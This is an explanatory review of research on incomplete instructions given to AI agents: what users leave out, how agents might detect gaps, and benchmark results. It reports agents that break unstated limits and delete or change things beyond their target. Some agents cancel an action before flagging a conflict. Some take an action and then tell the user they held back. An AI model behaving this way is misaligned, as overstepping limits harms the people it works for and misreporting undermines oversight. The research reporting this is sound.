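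People can overlook a preference until they see an agent go against it. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), people who asked an agent to buy something such as toothpaste often didn't specify the brand until they saw the agent going against their preference. Such a mistake is easy to correct when the agent is filling a shopping basket, but it may be impossible to undo when the agent is deleting files.

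### What three researchers added to their questions

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares people's first requests to deep research agents with the ones that finally worked. These agents search for documents over many steps and write long reports, usually with citations. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, spent two weeks asking an agent called DR Tulu questions from their own work. When an answer fell short, they rewrote the question until they were satisfied. The agent could not take follow-up messages, so each version had to be complete in itself.

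This produced 203 pairs of first and final questions. In 176 of them, the final question contained information missing from the first. Wen and Dong sorted the additions into three categories. Scope, such as a time period, place or population, was missing from 45% of the 176 first questions. Precise technical terms were missing from 37%, and preferences about the answer, such as the criteria for a comparison, from 33%. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

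The 176 pairs are 87% of the total, but this doesn't measure how often people ask incomplete questions in general. The participants shared only conversations in which they had reformulated a question, so every question that worked the first time is missing. There were only three participants, so one person's habits could also shift the percentages substantially.

The participants also may not have known what they left out. Someone new to a field may learn the right technical term from the agent's first report and use it in the next question. In the earlier classification, that term was unknown rather than forgotten, so they could not have supplied it by writing the first question more carefully.

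### What agents did with the gaps

Wen and colleagues then tested how much such gaps matter. They took questions from three existing collections and had a language model remove the scope, blur the technical terms, remove the preferences, or make all three changes. To check that the results resembled real questions, they applied the same method to the researchers' final questions and asked a second model to tell the altered versions from the human first attempts. The second model was right 58% of the time in one run and 54% in another, compared with 50% for guessing.

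Three agents answered the complete and shortened questions. A separate model scored every answer by how well it met the need expressed in the complete question. Removing scope and blurring the terms each significantly lowered scores in seven of the nine combinations of agent and question collection. Removing preferences did so in only four. The table gives the results when the researchers removed everything they could. "Unaware" means the agent answered with no sign of having noticed a gap.

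| Questions | Agent | Score, complete question | Score, all details removed | Asked | Stated an assumption | Unaware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.2% | 12.6% | 87.2% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 | 0.22 | 18.1% | 7.6% | 74.3% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi-DR | 0.84 | 0.33 | 1.2% | 6.0% | 92.8% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.48 | 0.31 | 1.0% | 12.9% | 86.1% |
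| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.52 | 0.38 | 12.9% | 13.9% | 73.1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi-DR | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.5% | 15.5% | 84.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.46 | 0.26 | 1.0% | 51.0% | 48.0% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12.6% | 32.6% | 54.7% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi-DR | 0.43 | 0.26 | 2.0% | 18.0% | 80.0% |

A large drop is unsurprising when a question has lost all its important details, since even a human expert would have to guess. It is more worrying that the agents were unaware of the missing details in most runs in eight of the nine rows, and that DR Tulu almost never asked about them. Two of the agents use small models and GPT-5.4 already has successors, so newer agents may notice more often.

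Citation accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. For the two agents that cite their sources, Wen and colleagues measured how often a cited document supported the claim attached to it. Removing all the details barely changed the rate, which went from 50.5% to 50.9% for DR Tulu and from 70.9% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. Neither change was significant. The agents had written equally well-supported answers to a different question. For example, when a question about an inhaled drug for bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote largely about patients coughing up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

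The agents' searches suggest where the replacement details came from. When the question contained less information, the agents took fewer of their search terms from it, and more of the terms had no source that the researchers could trace. The researchers attribute these terms to what the model had learned in training. The agents also found more new documents but made no greater use of them in later searches.

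Some omissions did no harm. When the researchers removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about treating eczema with methotrexate, DR Tulu covered severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score.

In three of the four types of shortened question, quality fell more in runs where the agent stated an assumption than in runs where it noticed nothing missing. Wen and colleagues suggest that the agents may have overlooked mild gaps, which they could fill with a plausible guess, and noticed the serious ones. If so, the larger drop may be due to harder cases rather than to stating assumptions.

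Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that 80 of 100 questions have a mild gap that lowers the score by 5 points, and 20 have a severe gap that lowers it by 30. The agent notices 5 of the mild gaps and 15 of the severe ones, and states an assumption each time, which always recovers 3 points. The average loss is then (5 × 2 + 15 × 27)/20, or about 21 points, with a stated assumption, and (75 × 5 + 5 × 30)/80, or about 7 points, without one. The average loss is about three times as large with a stated assumption, even though stating one helped every time. To find out whether it helps in practice, researchers would have to run the same questions with and without an instruction to state assumptions.

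### What developers left out of requests to edit code

*Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) studied a simpler tool at Google. A developer highlights some code and types a short request, usually 15 words or fewer, and a model proposes an edit that the developer can accept or discard. The researchers analysed 72 requests that had produced unsatisfactory edits. They obtained the edit the developer wanted for each request, either from the developer's own submission or from the code half an hour later. A language model suggested what each request lacked, and three of the researchers checked its suggestions and developed five categories from them.

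| Missing information | Requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifics, such as a name, value or type | 28 | "fill result vector" does not give the vector's type |
| Plan: which operations or functions to use | 28 | "replace with read -r-p" leaves the syntax open |
| Intent | 12 | "make it simpler" does not say which behaviour to preserve |
| Context from the rest of the code | 11 | A request to add a library does not say where it is |
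| Scope: where to make the change, and how widely | 6 | "surround values with #" does not say which values |

A request could fall into two categories. Five of the 72 seemed to lack nothing. The tool produced the desired edit for 43 of the 72 once the missing information was added. The rest failed at least partly for other reasons, such as the model's limits. Like Wen and colleagues, Nam and colleagues looked only at requests that had gone badly, so their figures don't show how often developers leave something out.

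The count for missing plans may also be too high. The researchers worked backwards from the developer's final code, but the developer might have been happy with a different version. In those cases, the developer had delegated the choice and left out nothing that mattered. The researchers judged some of the tool's edits to be better than the "desired" ones.

Scope was the most common gap in the research questions and the rarest here, probably because developers have to highlight code before typing, and that selection supplies most of the scope. If so, a tool's design can prevent some omissions even if people don't learn to write better instructions. A form that made the manager select a folder would remove any doubt about which exports she meant, but it would not address the legal hold.

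The developers also seemed reluctant to put effort into wording. About 7% of roughly 100,000 requests repeated the previous one exactly, and one developer sent the same words up to 13 times. Developers who did change a request usually changed little. Nam and colleagues suggest that developers weigh the effort of writing a better request against what they expect to gain from it. That is reasonable when they can discard a bad edit with a click. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) likewise treats missing requirements as less of a problem for end users, who can keep trying until a response satisfies them. But putting little effort into wording becomes dangerous if people do the same with agents whose actions they cannot undo.

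### How often instructions are incomplete

*Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to giving a base rate for incomplete instructions. Human annotators reviewed 100 sessions between users and coding agents, sampled at random regardless of how well they had gone. They judged 56% of the opening instructions incomplete, meaning that important requirements about scope, implementation, verification or delivery came up only later. They also judged that the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later requirements before the user stated them.

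The 56% could be too high as a measure of omission, because users wrote an average of 17 messages per session and may have formed some requirements along the way. It could also be too low, because it excludes requirements that nobody mentioned. As for the 52%, the agent could sometimes use errors and results that did not exist when the user wrote the opening instruction.

The sessions came from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of logs that open-source developers had agreed to publish. These early adopters may not resemble a manager with a shared drive. They also don't seem to change their minds much. A language model classified users as redirecting their goals in 4.6% of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type of user was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and corrects the agent in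 detail. Many of the later requirements were therefore probably things the user had wanted, or would have wanted, from the start.

Software companies have long had the same trouble with human developers. *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) asked 228 companies in ten countries to choose their five most critical problems from a list of 21. Incomplete or hidden requirements came first, chosen by 109 companies (48%), and 43 of these said the problem had been a major cause of project failure. Communication flaws between the team and the customer came second, chosen by 93. *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023) found that unclear goals and requirements were also among the main problems in machine-learning projects.

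The companies most often blamed incomplete requirements on the weak qualifications and inexperience of the people who gathered them, and next most often on time pressure. *Preventing Incomplete/Hidden Requirements* (Kalinowski, Felderer and colleagues, 2016) looks more closely at the Austrian and Brazilian answers to the same survey and also identifies missing knowledge of the client's field and unclear business needs as causes. Forgetting is not among the leading causes in either analysis. This is weak evidence that clients seldom forget, because one representative answered for each company and usually had no way of knowing what a client had failed to remember.

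In a software project, someone is normally responsible for drawing requirements out of the client, mostly through interviews, yet the companies in the survey still struggled. When the manager types a sentence to an agent, nobody has that job unless the agent takes it on.

### Comparison with what memory research predicts

Research on memory suggests that people will leave out steps that come after the goal (such as taking the original out of the photocopier), departures from the usual job, and requests that came from somebody else. The studies of research questions and code edits mostly found other omissions, such as the boundaries of a question, a technical term or the type of a variable, and none of their categories resembles a forgotten step after the goal.

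The choice of tasks explains part of the difference. A research question or a single edit leaves little to clean up and gives the agent few opportunities to do something forbidden, so forgotten last steps and missing limits could hardly appear. The method of finding omissions also matters. Wen and colleagues and Nam and colleagues both relied mainly on users who noticed a wrong result and responded to it, which would miss the open write access because it produces no result that looks wrong.

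Final steps do turn up in longer work. *TellOnce* (2026) built a test from 32 long transcripts of coding agents. It covers preferences on which users had to correct the agent, including clean-up requirements and rules about workflow and style. The researchers chose the 19 test tasks by hand, so the test does not show how common such corrections are. Liu and colleagues counted late requirements about verification and delivery but did not report the number.

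The categories also sort omissions by content, not cause, so the findings don't contradict the memory research. A requester has reason to worry about both sets of omissions. In the manager's sentence, the studies of real requests suggest that the gaps are the meaning of "old" and the choice between deleting and archiving, while memory research suggests that they are the legal hold and the write access. If she learns only from results that disappoint her, she will get better at saying which files she means but may keep leaving the write access open.

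## How an agent can notice that something is missing

The manager is unlikely to notice what her request leaves out, so the agent has to look for the gaps itself. It can compare several of its own attempts at the task, judge the wording of the request, check the request against a list of what such jobs normally need, or watch for conflicts while it works. These methods catch different omissions, and all of them sometimes produce false alarms.

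### Comparing several attempts

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same request differently each time. If a request has two reasonable readings, some answers might follow one and some the other. Several programming tools rely on this. They have a model write several programs from one description, run them all on the same test inputs, and group the programs that give the same outputs. More than one group suggests that the description left something unspecified, and the difference between the groups suggests what to ask.

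Richter and Papadakis (2026) tested that expectation in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*. Three models wrote ten programs for each task in three standard collections: 378 beginners' problems from MBPP, 164 from HumanEval and 182 competition problems from LiveCodeBench. All ten programs behaved identically and were wrong on over 10% of MBPP tasks, over 3% of HumanEval tasks and up to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks.

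One MBPP task asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The model's programs always returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest whole number. The tool cannot distinguish ten copies of the same wrong program from ten copies of the right one. It finds only one group in either case, so it detects no gap and asks nothing.

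Not all of these failures are due to omissions. The original descriptions are supposed to be complete, and a model may get a hard competition problem wrong in the same way ten times because it can't solve it. Making the LiveCodeBench descriptions less specific hardly changed how often this happened. MBPP is more informative because its rate rose from 10–11% to between 23% and 55% when the descriptions were ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. GPT-4.1-mini settled on a single wrong program in 32.3% of tasks when one or more requirements were removed.

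The method still helps with some gaps. Richter and Papadakis let GPT-4.1-mini ask a question whenever its programs disagreed, and a second model that knew the intended program answered. This raised the success rate on the incomplete MBPP tasks from 32.7% to 51.3%, compared with 75.8% for the complete descriptions. On the tasks that failed even with questions, the programs ended up agreeing on the wrong behavior. The model could only ask about differences between its own programs, so if two wrong programs treated an empty list differently, it asked about empty lists.

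Finding rare readings takes many attempts, which is expensive. If a reading turns up in a fraction ε of attempts, the chance that k attempts all miss it is (1 − ε)^k. With ten attempts, the chance of missing a reading is about 11% if it turns up 20% of the time, and about 60% if it turns up 5% of the time. To be 95% confident of seeing any reading that turns up at least 1% of the time, the tool needs about 300 attempts. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost over $391 for the MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten attempts. Even 300 attempts won't reveal the reading the requester had in mind if the model never produces it.

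The agent in the running example can delete the files only once, but it can first draw up ten plans and compare which files each would remove. The plans would probably differ on what counts as "old", and perhaps on whether to delete or archive. But if nothing the agent has seen mentions the legal hold, all ten plans will delete the files under it and probably leave the write access open. The agent should compare the plans' results, not their steps. Otherwise differences in folder order, which the manager doesn't care about, will look like a gap in the instructions.

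### Judging the request itself

A method that needs less computation is to ask the model whether the request is clear before it starts. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compares how well models judge this when asked with what they do when they simply answer. The study used 575 ambiguous and 425 clear questions from AmbigQA, a collection in which people had marked the questions with more than one reasonable answer. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because each film version has a different answer.

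Su and Cardie had ten models answer every question, and another model recorded whether each response included a clarifying question. In a separate test, the same models judged whether each question was ambiguous. Su and Cardie ran both tests with and without relevant Wikipedia passages. The first two columns of figures below show the judgements without passages, and the last two show how often the models asked for clarification when answering an ambiguous question.

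| Model | Called ambiguous questions ambiguous | Called clear questions ambiguous | Asked, no passages | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
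| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Nine of the ten models recognised more than half of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but none asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time when answering. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect ambiguity without indicating it in their answers. They suggest, but did not test, that rewarding models for answers people rate as helpful trains them to suppress expressions of uncertainty.

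Some of the models' apparent ability to recognize ambiguity is just a readiness to say "ambiguous" when the prompt raises the possibility. On average, they called 62% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 49% of the clear ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a gap of 24 percentage points, while Qwen2.5 14B hardly distinguished between the two kinds of question. All ten models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

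Supplying the passages made eight of the ten models ask less often, and none asked more. It also reduced the rate at which GPT-4o recognised ambiguous questions from 80.3% to 62.4%. Su and Cardie think that models take the presence of relevant text as a sign that they can answer the question. If so, agents are at particular risk because they nearly always have relevant text. Once the agent has listed the customer exports, for example, it has plenty of relevant text, but the list doesn't show how old an export must be to count as "old".

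The models also tended to find different ambiguities than people did. They more often attributed ambiguity to two things sharing a name, and less often to an unclear scope. An agent that judges the manager's sentence might therefore notice that two folders are called "customer exports" before it notices that she hasn't said how much of a folder to clear.

This method can find "old" and "clear out" because both are in the sentence. It is unlikely to find the legal hold, the nightly report or the write access, because no word in the sentence is unclear on those points.

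### Comparing the request with a list

An agent can notice what an instruction leaves out only if it has another source for what should be there. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, proposed having a model name the missing information before it decides whether it has enough to answer. They reasoned that simple prompts often fail when the answer has to be inferred rather than read directly from the text. The quality of the model's suggestions still depends on how well it understands what the task needs.

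Lawyers have a better idea than most people of what they need to know, so law is a good field for testing whether models can find what a request lacks. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) removes important facts from 58 complete legal questions to make 144 incomplete versions. The questions cover six areas of law and 24 US jurisdictions, and practising attorneys annotated them. The benchmark sorts the missing facts into eight categories under three headings: switch, gating and fatal prerequisite. Judging by these names, a switch changes which rule applies, a gate determines whether a rule applies at all, and a claim fails without its fatal prerequisite.

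The benchmark scores models with F2, which combines recall, the share of the missing facts that the model names, with precision, the share of the facts it names that really are missing. With precision P and recall R, the formula is

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

The formula gives more weight to recall, so overlooking a missing fact lowers the score more than asking for an unnecessary one. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a language model, uses the same measure in a similar test. One question in that test concerns a goat that injured two farmhands, and omits which state's law applies and who owns the goat. A model that lists both missing facts and two unnecessary ones has recall of 1 and precision of 0.5, so it scores 0.83. A model that lists only the owner as missing has recall of 0.5 and precision of 1, so it scores 0.56.

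None of the ten models tested on *InsufficiencyBench* scored above 0.46, and the median recall was 0.44. Some models hedged about everything, while others invented the missing facts and answered without saying so. None both pointed out the gaps in incomplete questions and answered complete ones directly. *LexPilot* (2026) similarly found that, in Chinese civil cases, three models told people that essential details were missing only 4.2% to 7.3% of the time.

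These models had to work out which facts mattered. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested what happens when the software lists those facts first. They worked with the Colorado agency that decides unemployment benefit claims, whose training guides set out the facts an official must establish. Four AI systems received the relevant law and guidance along with each case. When a case lacked a necessary fact, the systems correctly held off deciding only 15% of the time on average. In one example, where a worker had lost a job over drug use, the law imposed five requirements, and the systems ruled on the claim even though the case file had no information about one of them.

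Afane and colleagues developed SPEC, a method that extracts the requirements from the law and the facts from the case, then checks each requirement against the facts. It lists any requirement without enough support as a gap and decides the claim only if there are no gaps. SPEC was right in 89% of all cases, including both complete and incomplete ones. More elaborate prompts with instructions to wait when information was missing also improved results on incomplete cases, but they made the systems withhold decisions on clear cases too.

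Few office jobs come with a statute, so a team could write its own list for deleting files in bulk, perhaps from a SHERPA table like the one for the manager's job. The list would cover the cut-off date, legal holds, programs that use the files, sole copies and access to close afterwards. An agent that checked the instruction against this list would find that it mentions none of these items. Of the four methods, only this one is likely to find the open write access, because a missing last step doesn't make any wording unclear or cause a conflict during the work.

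The agent can use the checklist to notice that the instruction doesn't mention legal holds, but it can't tell from the checklist whether a hold exists. Like a SHERPA table, the checklist also lacks anything its writers forgot. If they forgot to include a check for sole copies, the agent will delete the only copy of the do-not-contact list and report that it completed every check.

### Looking for conflicts during the work

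An agent can notice some gaps only when it opens the drive and finds, for example, the file marked "HOLD". Before it deletes anything, it has to compare what it finds with what the instruction led it to expect.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests whether agents stop when they should and only then. It uses 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task differs in a single detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools, and there the agent should refuse or ask for clarification. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always stops scores zero, and one that decides at random whether to act can expect at most 25%.

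The tasks cover eight situations. In five, the agent could see the problem before using any tools: missing information, an ambiguous action, conflicting requirements, high stakes, or a lack of suitable tools. In the other three, the problem appears during the work, when a tool fails, two sources disagree, or an unexpected risk emerges. One task is to write a briefing on the approved 2024 draft of a law. The file's details give 2024 as the approved version, but in the variant of the task where the agent should stop, the official register gives 2025.

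The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. On average, models did the right thing in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. Models with similar pass rates can have opposite strengths. Claude Opus 4.7 passed almost as many pairs as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it was more reliable at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more reliable at acting (90.5%) than at stopping (65.4%).

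Agents did worst when sources disagreed, passing 28% of those pairs. This happens when the manager asks the agent to clear the folder but a file in the folder contains an instruction to keep it.

In 74% of the failures that arose during the work, a tool had already returned the warning sign and the agent carried on anyway, so looking harder would not have prevented them. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. In 2.6% of the runs where they should have stopped, agents took the action and then told the user they had held back. Agents were also no more careful when a task involved an action that would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of those tasks, compared with 61.8% of the tasks that only called for a report.

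A harness could make the agent inspect the drive before it gets permission to delete, so that it doesn't discover the hold too late. The harness would also have to make the agent account for anything that conflicts with the instruction, because agents often read a warning and ignore it.

The manager has never heard of the nightly report, so inspection is the best way to find it. But the agent has to search the scheduled jobs as well as the folder, which it is more likely to do if a checklist includes that step. If the legal department recorded the hold only in an email, the agent will find no conflict on the drive, however carefully it looks.

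### Why a missing item is harder to find than a vague word

The model can examine a vague word like "old" because it appears in the manager's sentence, even if she hasn't defined it. But nothing in the sentence indicates that there is a legal hold, and models seem to have particular trouble with this kind of absence.

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of it removed, and asked them to list what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time, scored 69.6% on a measure that weights precision and recall equally. Three models were also tested on finding added lines, which they did far more reliably than finding missing ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss gaps because attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one piece of text to others, looks up text that is present,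 and a gap contains none. Putting a marker wherever a line had been removed raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models score notes of medical consultations against the transcripts. They measured how often a model scored a flawed note lower than its correct version. Guessing would be right half the time. Across eight ways of setting up the check, models were right 79% to 94% of the time when the flaw was added or altered content, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. In another study they cite, doctors reviewing drafts caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they missed most of both.

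Fox and colleagues argue that asking "Is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check. In their method, which resembles SPEC, the model lists the facts in the transcript and then checks whether the note contains each one. The best version was an improvement, but it detected only 36.9% of notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

In both studies, the model had a complete original to compare with. The agent has only the manager's sentence, which makes its task harder, so these results probably overstate how well an agent using the same models would do.

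The results from *AgentAbstain* seem to show the opposite. Averaged over the 17 models, agents passed 51% of the pairs with missing information and only 39% of those with an ambiguous action. This is probably because the benchmark's missing information often leaves a visible gap. A tool for sending email has a field for the recipient, so if the instruction names nobody, the agent has to leave the field empty or invent a name. A tool for deleting files has no field for legal holds, so an instruction that omits one leaves no such gap. The lack of a visible gap may also be why answering agents' questions helped so little with missing limits in the tests by Huang and colleagues.

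An absent item is therefore hardest to find when nothing marks where it should be, but designers can add a marker. If the delete tool required the agent to fill in a field called "files to keep, and why", the missing legal hold would be easier to notice, much as the markers that Fu and colleagues inserted made omissions easier to find.

### False alarms

Telling a model to look for gaps makes it report more of them, including gaps that don't exist. In one set-up that Fox and colleagues tested, models checked only whether the transcript supported the note's contents. They flagged about 10% of the notes with omissions and 9% of the complete ones. When the researchers added an instruction to look for missing information, the rates rose to 40% and 32%. Similarly, an agent told to be careful about incomplete instructions may flag more instructions as incomplete, whether or not they are.

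The damage depends on how common serious gaps are. The table applies the detection and false-alarm rates reported above to 1,000 hypothetical instructions, 100 of which have a serious gap. The rates come from different tasks, so the results are only illustrative.

| Source of the rates | Real gaps found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging ambiguity, average of Su and Cardie's ten models | 62 | 445 | 12% |
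| Listing and checking in one step, Fox and colleagues | 37 | 56 | 40% |
| Listing and checking in separate steps, Fox and colleagues | 25 | 24 | 51% |

The first method finds the most gaps, but seven out of eight of its warnings would be false, so a manager who received them would soon stop reading them. The other two methods give more believable warnings but miss most of the gaps. If serious gaps were rarer, a smaller share of each method's warnings would be correct.

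A false alarm is much less of a problem if the agent can check it without involving the manager. If the list includes checking for legal holds, the agent can search the company's register of holds and needs to tell her only if it finds one or has no register to search. But it can't look up the cut-off for "old", because she hasn't decided on one.

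## When the missing item is a limit on the agent's actions

A missing limit is the most dangerous omission because the agent can finish the task without it. Suppose a manager wants an agent to clear a folder of old exports, some of which must be kept because of a legal hold. If she forgets to say what to do with the exports, the agent gets stuck or does something she is likely to notice. If she forgets to mention the hold, the agent deletes the files and reports that the folder is clear, and nobody sees a problem until the company's lawyers ask for one of them.

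### Finished tasks, broken limits

The tests by Huang and colleagues, described earlier, show this because they scored completion separately from compliance. The 48 tasks included scheduling a meeting, compiling a sales report and setting permissions on a directory. Five models attempted each task three times with every combination of four harnesses and the seven kinds of instructions in the table below, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if it was both complete and compliant. It was complete if the agent produced the required result by the required steps, and compliant if the agent broke none of the limits in the full instructions, including any that the researchers had removed.

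| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal vague | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context vague | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Limits vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the limits were missing, agents finished the task about as often as with full instructions, but every run that finished had broken at least one limit. In another 17.8% of runs, agents broke a limit without finishing. When the goal was missing, agents mostly failed harmlessly, and in 80.0% of runs they neither finished the task nor broke a limit.

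Agents also seldom asked the user for information or permission when the limits were missing. They did so in 4.9% of those runs, compared with 15.6% when the context was missing and 31.8% when the goal was missing. For the earlier estimates of what full answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues took each run in which the agent had asked something and replaced its result with the average result of the same model and harness on the same task with full instructions. They kept the original results of all other runs.

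When the limits were missing, no run succeeded, so the estimate depends entirely on the 4.9% of runs in which agents asked a question. Those agents would have succeeded 64.8% of the time with full instructions, which gives an estimated success rate of about 3.2%. The estimated gain was much larger when the goal was missing, mainly because agents asked far more often. If they had asked in every run, the estimate would be 76.5% in both cases, the same as the success rate with full instructions.

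Even 3.2% is a generous estimate, because the method assumes that the answer to the agent's question supplies everything that was missing, and it ignores any limit the agent broke before asking. An agent would get credit for asking whether it was allowed to open a forbidden file, even if it had already opened it.

How often agents ask depends partly on the harness. When the limits were missing, DeepSeek-V4-Pro asked in 25.7% of its runs in the NullClaw harness and in none of its runs in the OpenClaw harness. NullClaw may make agents ask more in general, since they also asked more often there when nothing was missing.

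Huang and colleagues advise people who are short of time to write down the limits first, then the goal, then the context. They did not test this advice, but it makes sense. The agent is much more likely to ask about a missing goal than about a missing limit, so leaving out the goal is less risky for the manager.

### Whether the agent is to blame

Counting these runs as violations may seem unfair, since an agent can't be blamed for breaking a rule nobody gave it. The way the researchers removed the limits supports this objection. They deleted the warnings from the request and toned down the descriptions of the forbidden tools, but left the tools in place with names that made them sound relevant.

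In one task, the agent has to find three times for a meeting with a customer and draft the invitation. The full request tells it not to open protected profiles or validation packets, and the descriptions of the two tools that open them warn that they expose private information and are not needed. In the version without limits, the descriptions mention only "the readiness profile for this task" and "the complete validation packet for this task", and the request tells the agent to use any readiness or validation material that seems useful. An agent that opened both was following the request's suggestion, and a careful new employee would probably have done the same. The researchers' procedure allowed such suggestions but did not require them, so other tasks may have been less misleading.

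The agents obeyed limits when told about them. Huang and colleagues tested one combination of model and harness on 33 tasks in which the same two kinds of forbidden tool were available in every version. The agent exposed protected data in none of 99 runs with full instructions, 56 of 99 with vague limits and 98 of 99 with no stated limits.

The zero in the table therefore shows that agents treat an available tool as permitted unless something indicates otherwise. It does not show that they ignore limits they could have inferred, and it is not a rate for agent work in general.

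*BARC-Bench* (2026) is a fairer test of whether agents can work out a limit. It includes 23 tasks in which nobody states the limit but documents in the agent's environment imply it. Models failed these tasks mostly because they did not recognise the limit, even though they had the documents they needed, so the objection does not apply to these failures.

An agent that deletes files under a legal hold may or may not be at fault. If the folder contains a file named "HOLD - do not delete", it is fair to criticise the agent for deleting it. If the legal department mentioned the hold only in conversation, the agent had no way to know. It can assume that the manager forbids what nearly any requester would forbid, but that does not cover a hold on particular files. The files are lost even if the agent is not to blame, so somebody still has to state the limit or make it impossible to break.

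### Danger alone does not make agents hesitate

An agent that doesn't know the limits could still be more careful when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* tested whether agents do this with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark built from the 69 families of software-operations tasks described earlier. For each family, the researchers wrote 32 versions of the instruction (2,208 in all) and kept the files and tools the same. The versions combined four levels of clarity about what to do, four about which object to do it to, and two levels of potential damage. The action affected a contained system at the lower level of damage and a shared or production system at the higher level, where a mistake would spread to other people and be impossible to undo.

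Five combinations of model and harness carried out the instructions with nobody approving their actions. A program then compared the state of the system before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the right object and nothing else.

Signs that the damage could spread barely reduced how often agents acted, from 65.5% of runs when the damage would be contained to 64.0%. The largest drop for any combination was five percentage points. Refusals rose only from 0.5% to 1.0% of runs, and agents that acted were no more accurate.

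The researchers think an unclear target prompts a question because the agent can see several candidates and ask which one the user means. A sign of danger doesn't point to a particular missing fact, so the agent has nothing specific to ask. They acknowledge that two levels of damage make a weaker test than four levels of clarity.

Vagueness about the object had a much larger effect. In runs where agents acted, they did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time when the instruction named the exact object, but 8.6% when it was vaguest about the object. Making the intended action less clear reduced this rate from 50.9% to 29.4%.

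The paper's abstract says that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8–67.8% of runs, but the main text correctly limits this figure to runs in which the agent acted. For example, the Codex harness with the model Codex-5.1-mini acted safely in 15.5% of all its runs and overstepped in 32.6%, so it overstepped in 32.6/(15.5 + 32.6), or 67.8%, of the runs in which it acted. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0–46.3%.

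| Harness and model | Acted | Asked | Overstepped, share of all runs | Overstepped, share of runs in which it acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 38.3% | 27.9% | 58% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 10.5% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4 | 83.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% | 56% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 44.5% | 27.0% | 56% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 31.8% | 32.6% | 68% |

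DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode overstepped in 46.3% of all its runs, compared with 27.0% for Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code. The two look equally safe if we count only the runs in which they acted, but DeepSeek-V4 acted far more often and hardly ever asked.

These figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers made most of the instructions vague on purpose and turned off the confirmations that many people leave on. The models they tested are also well behind current ones, so newer agents may be more careful.

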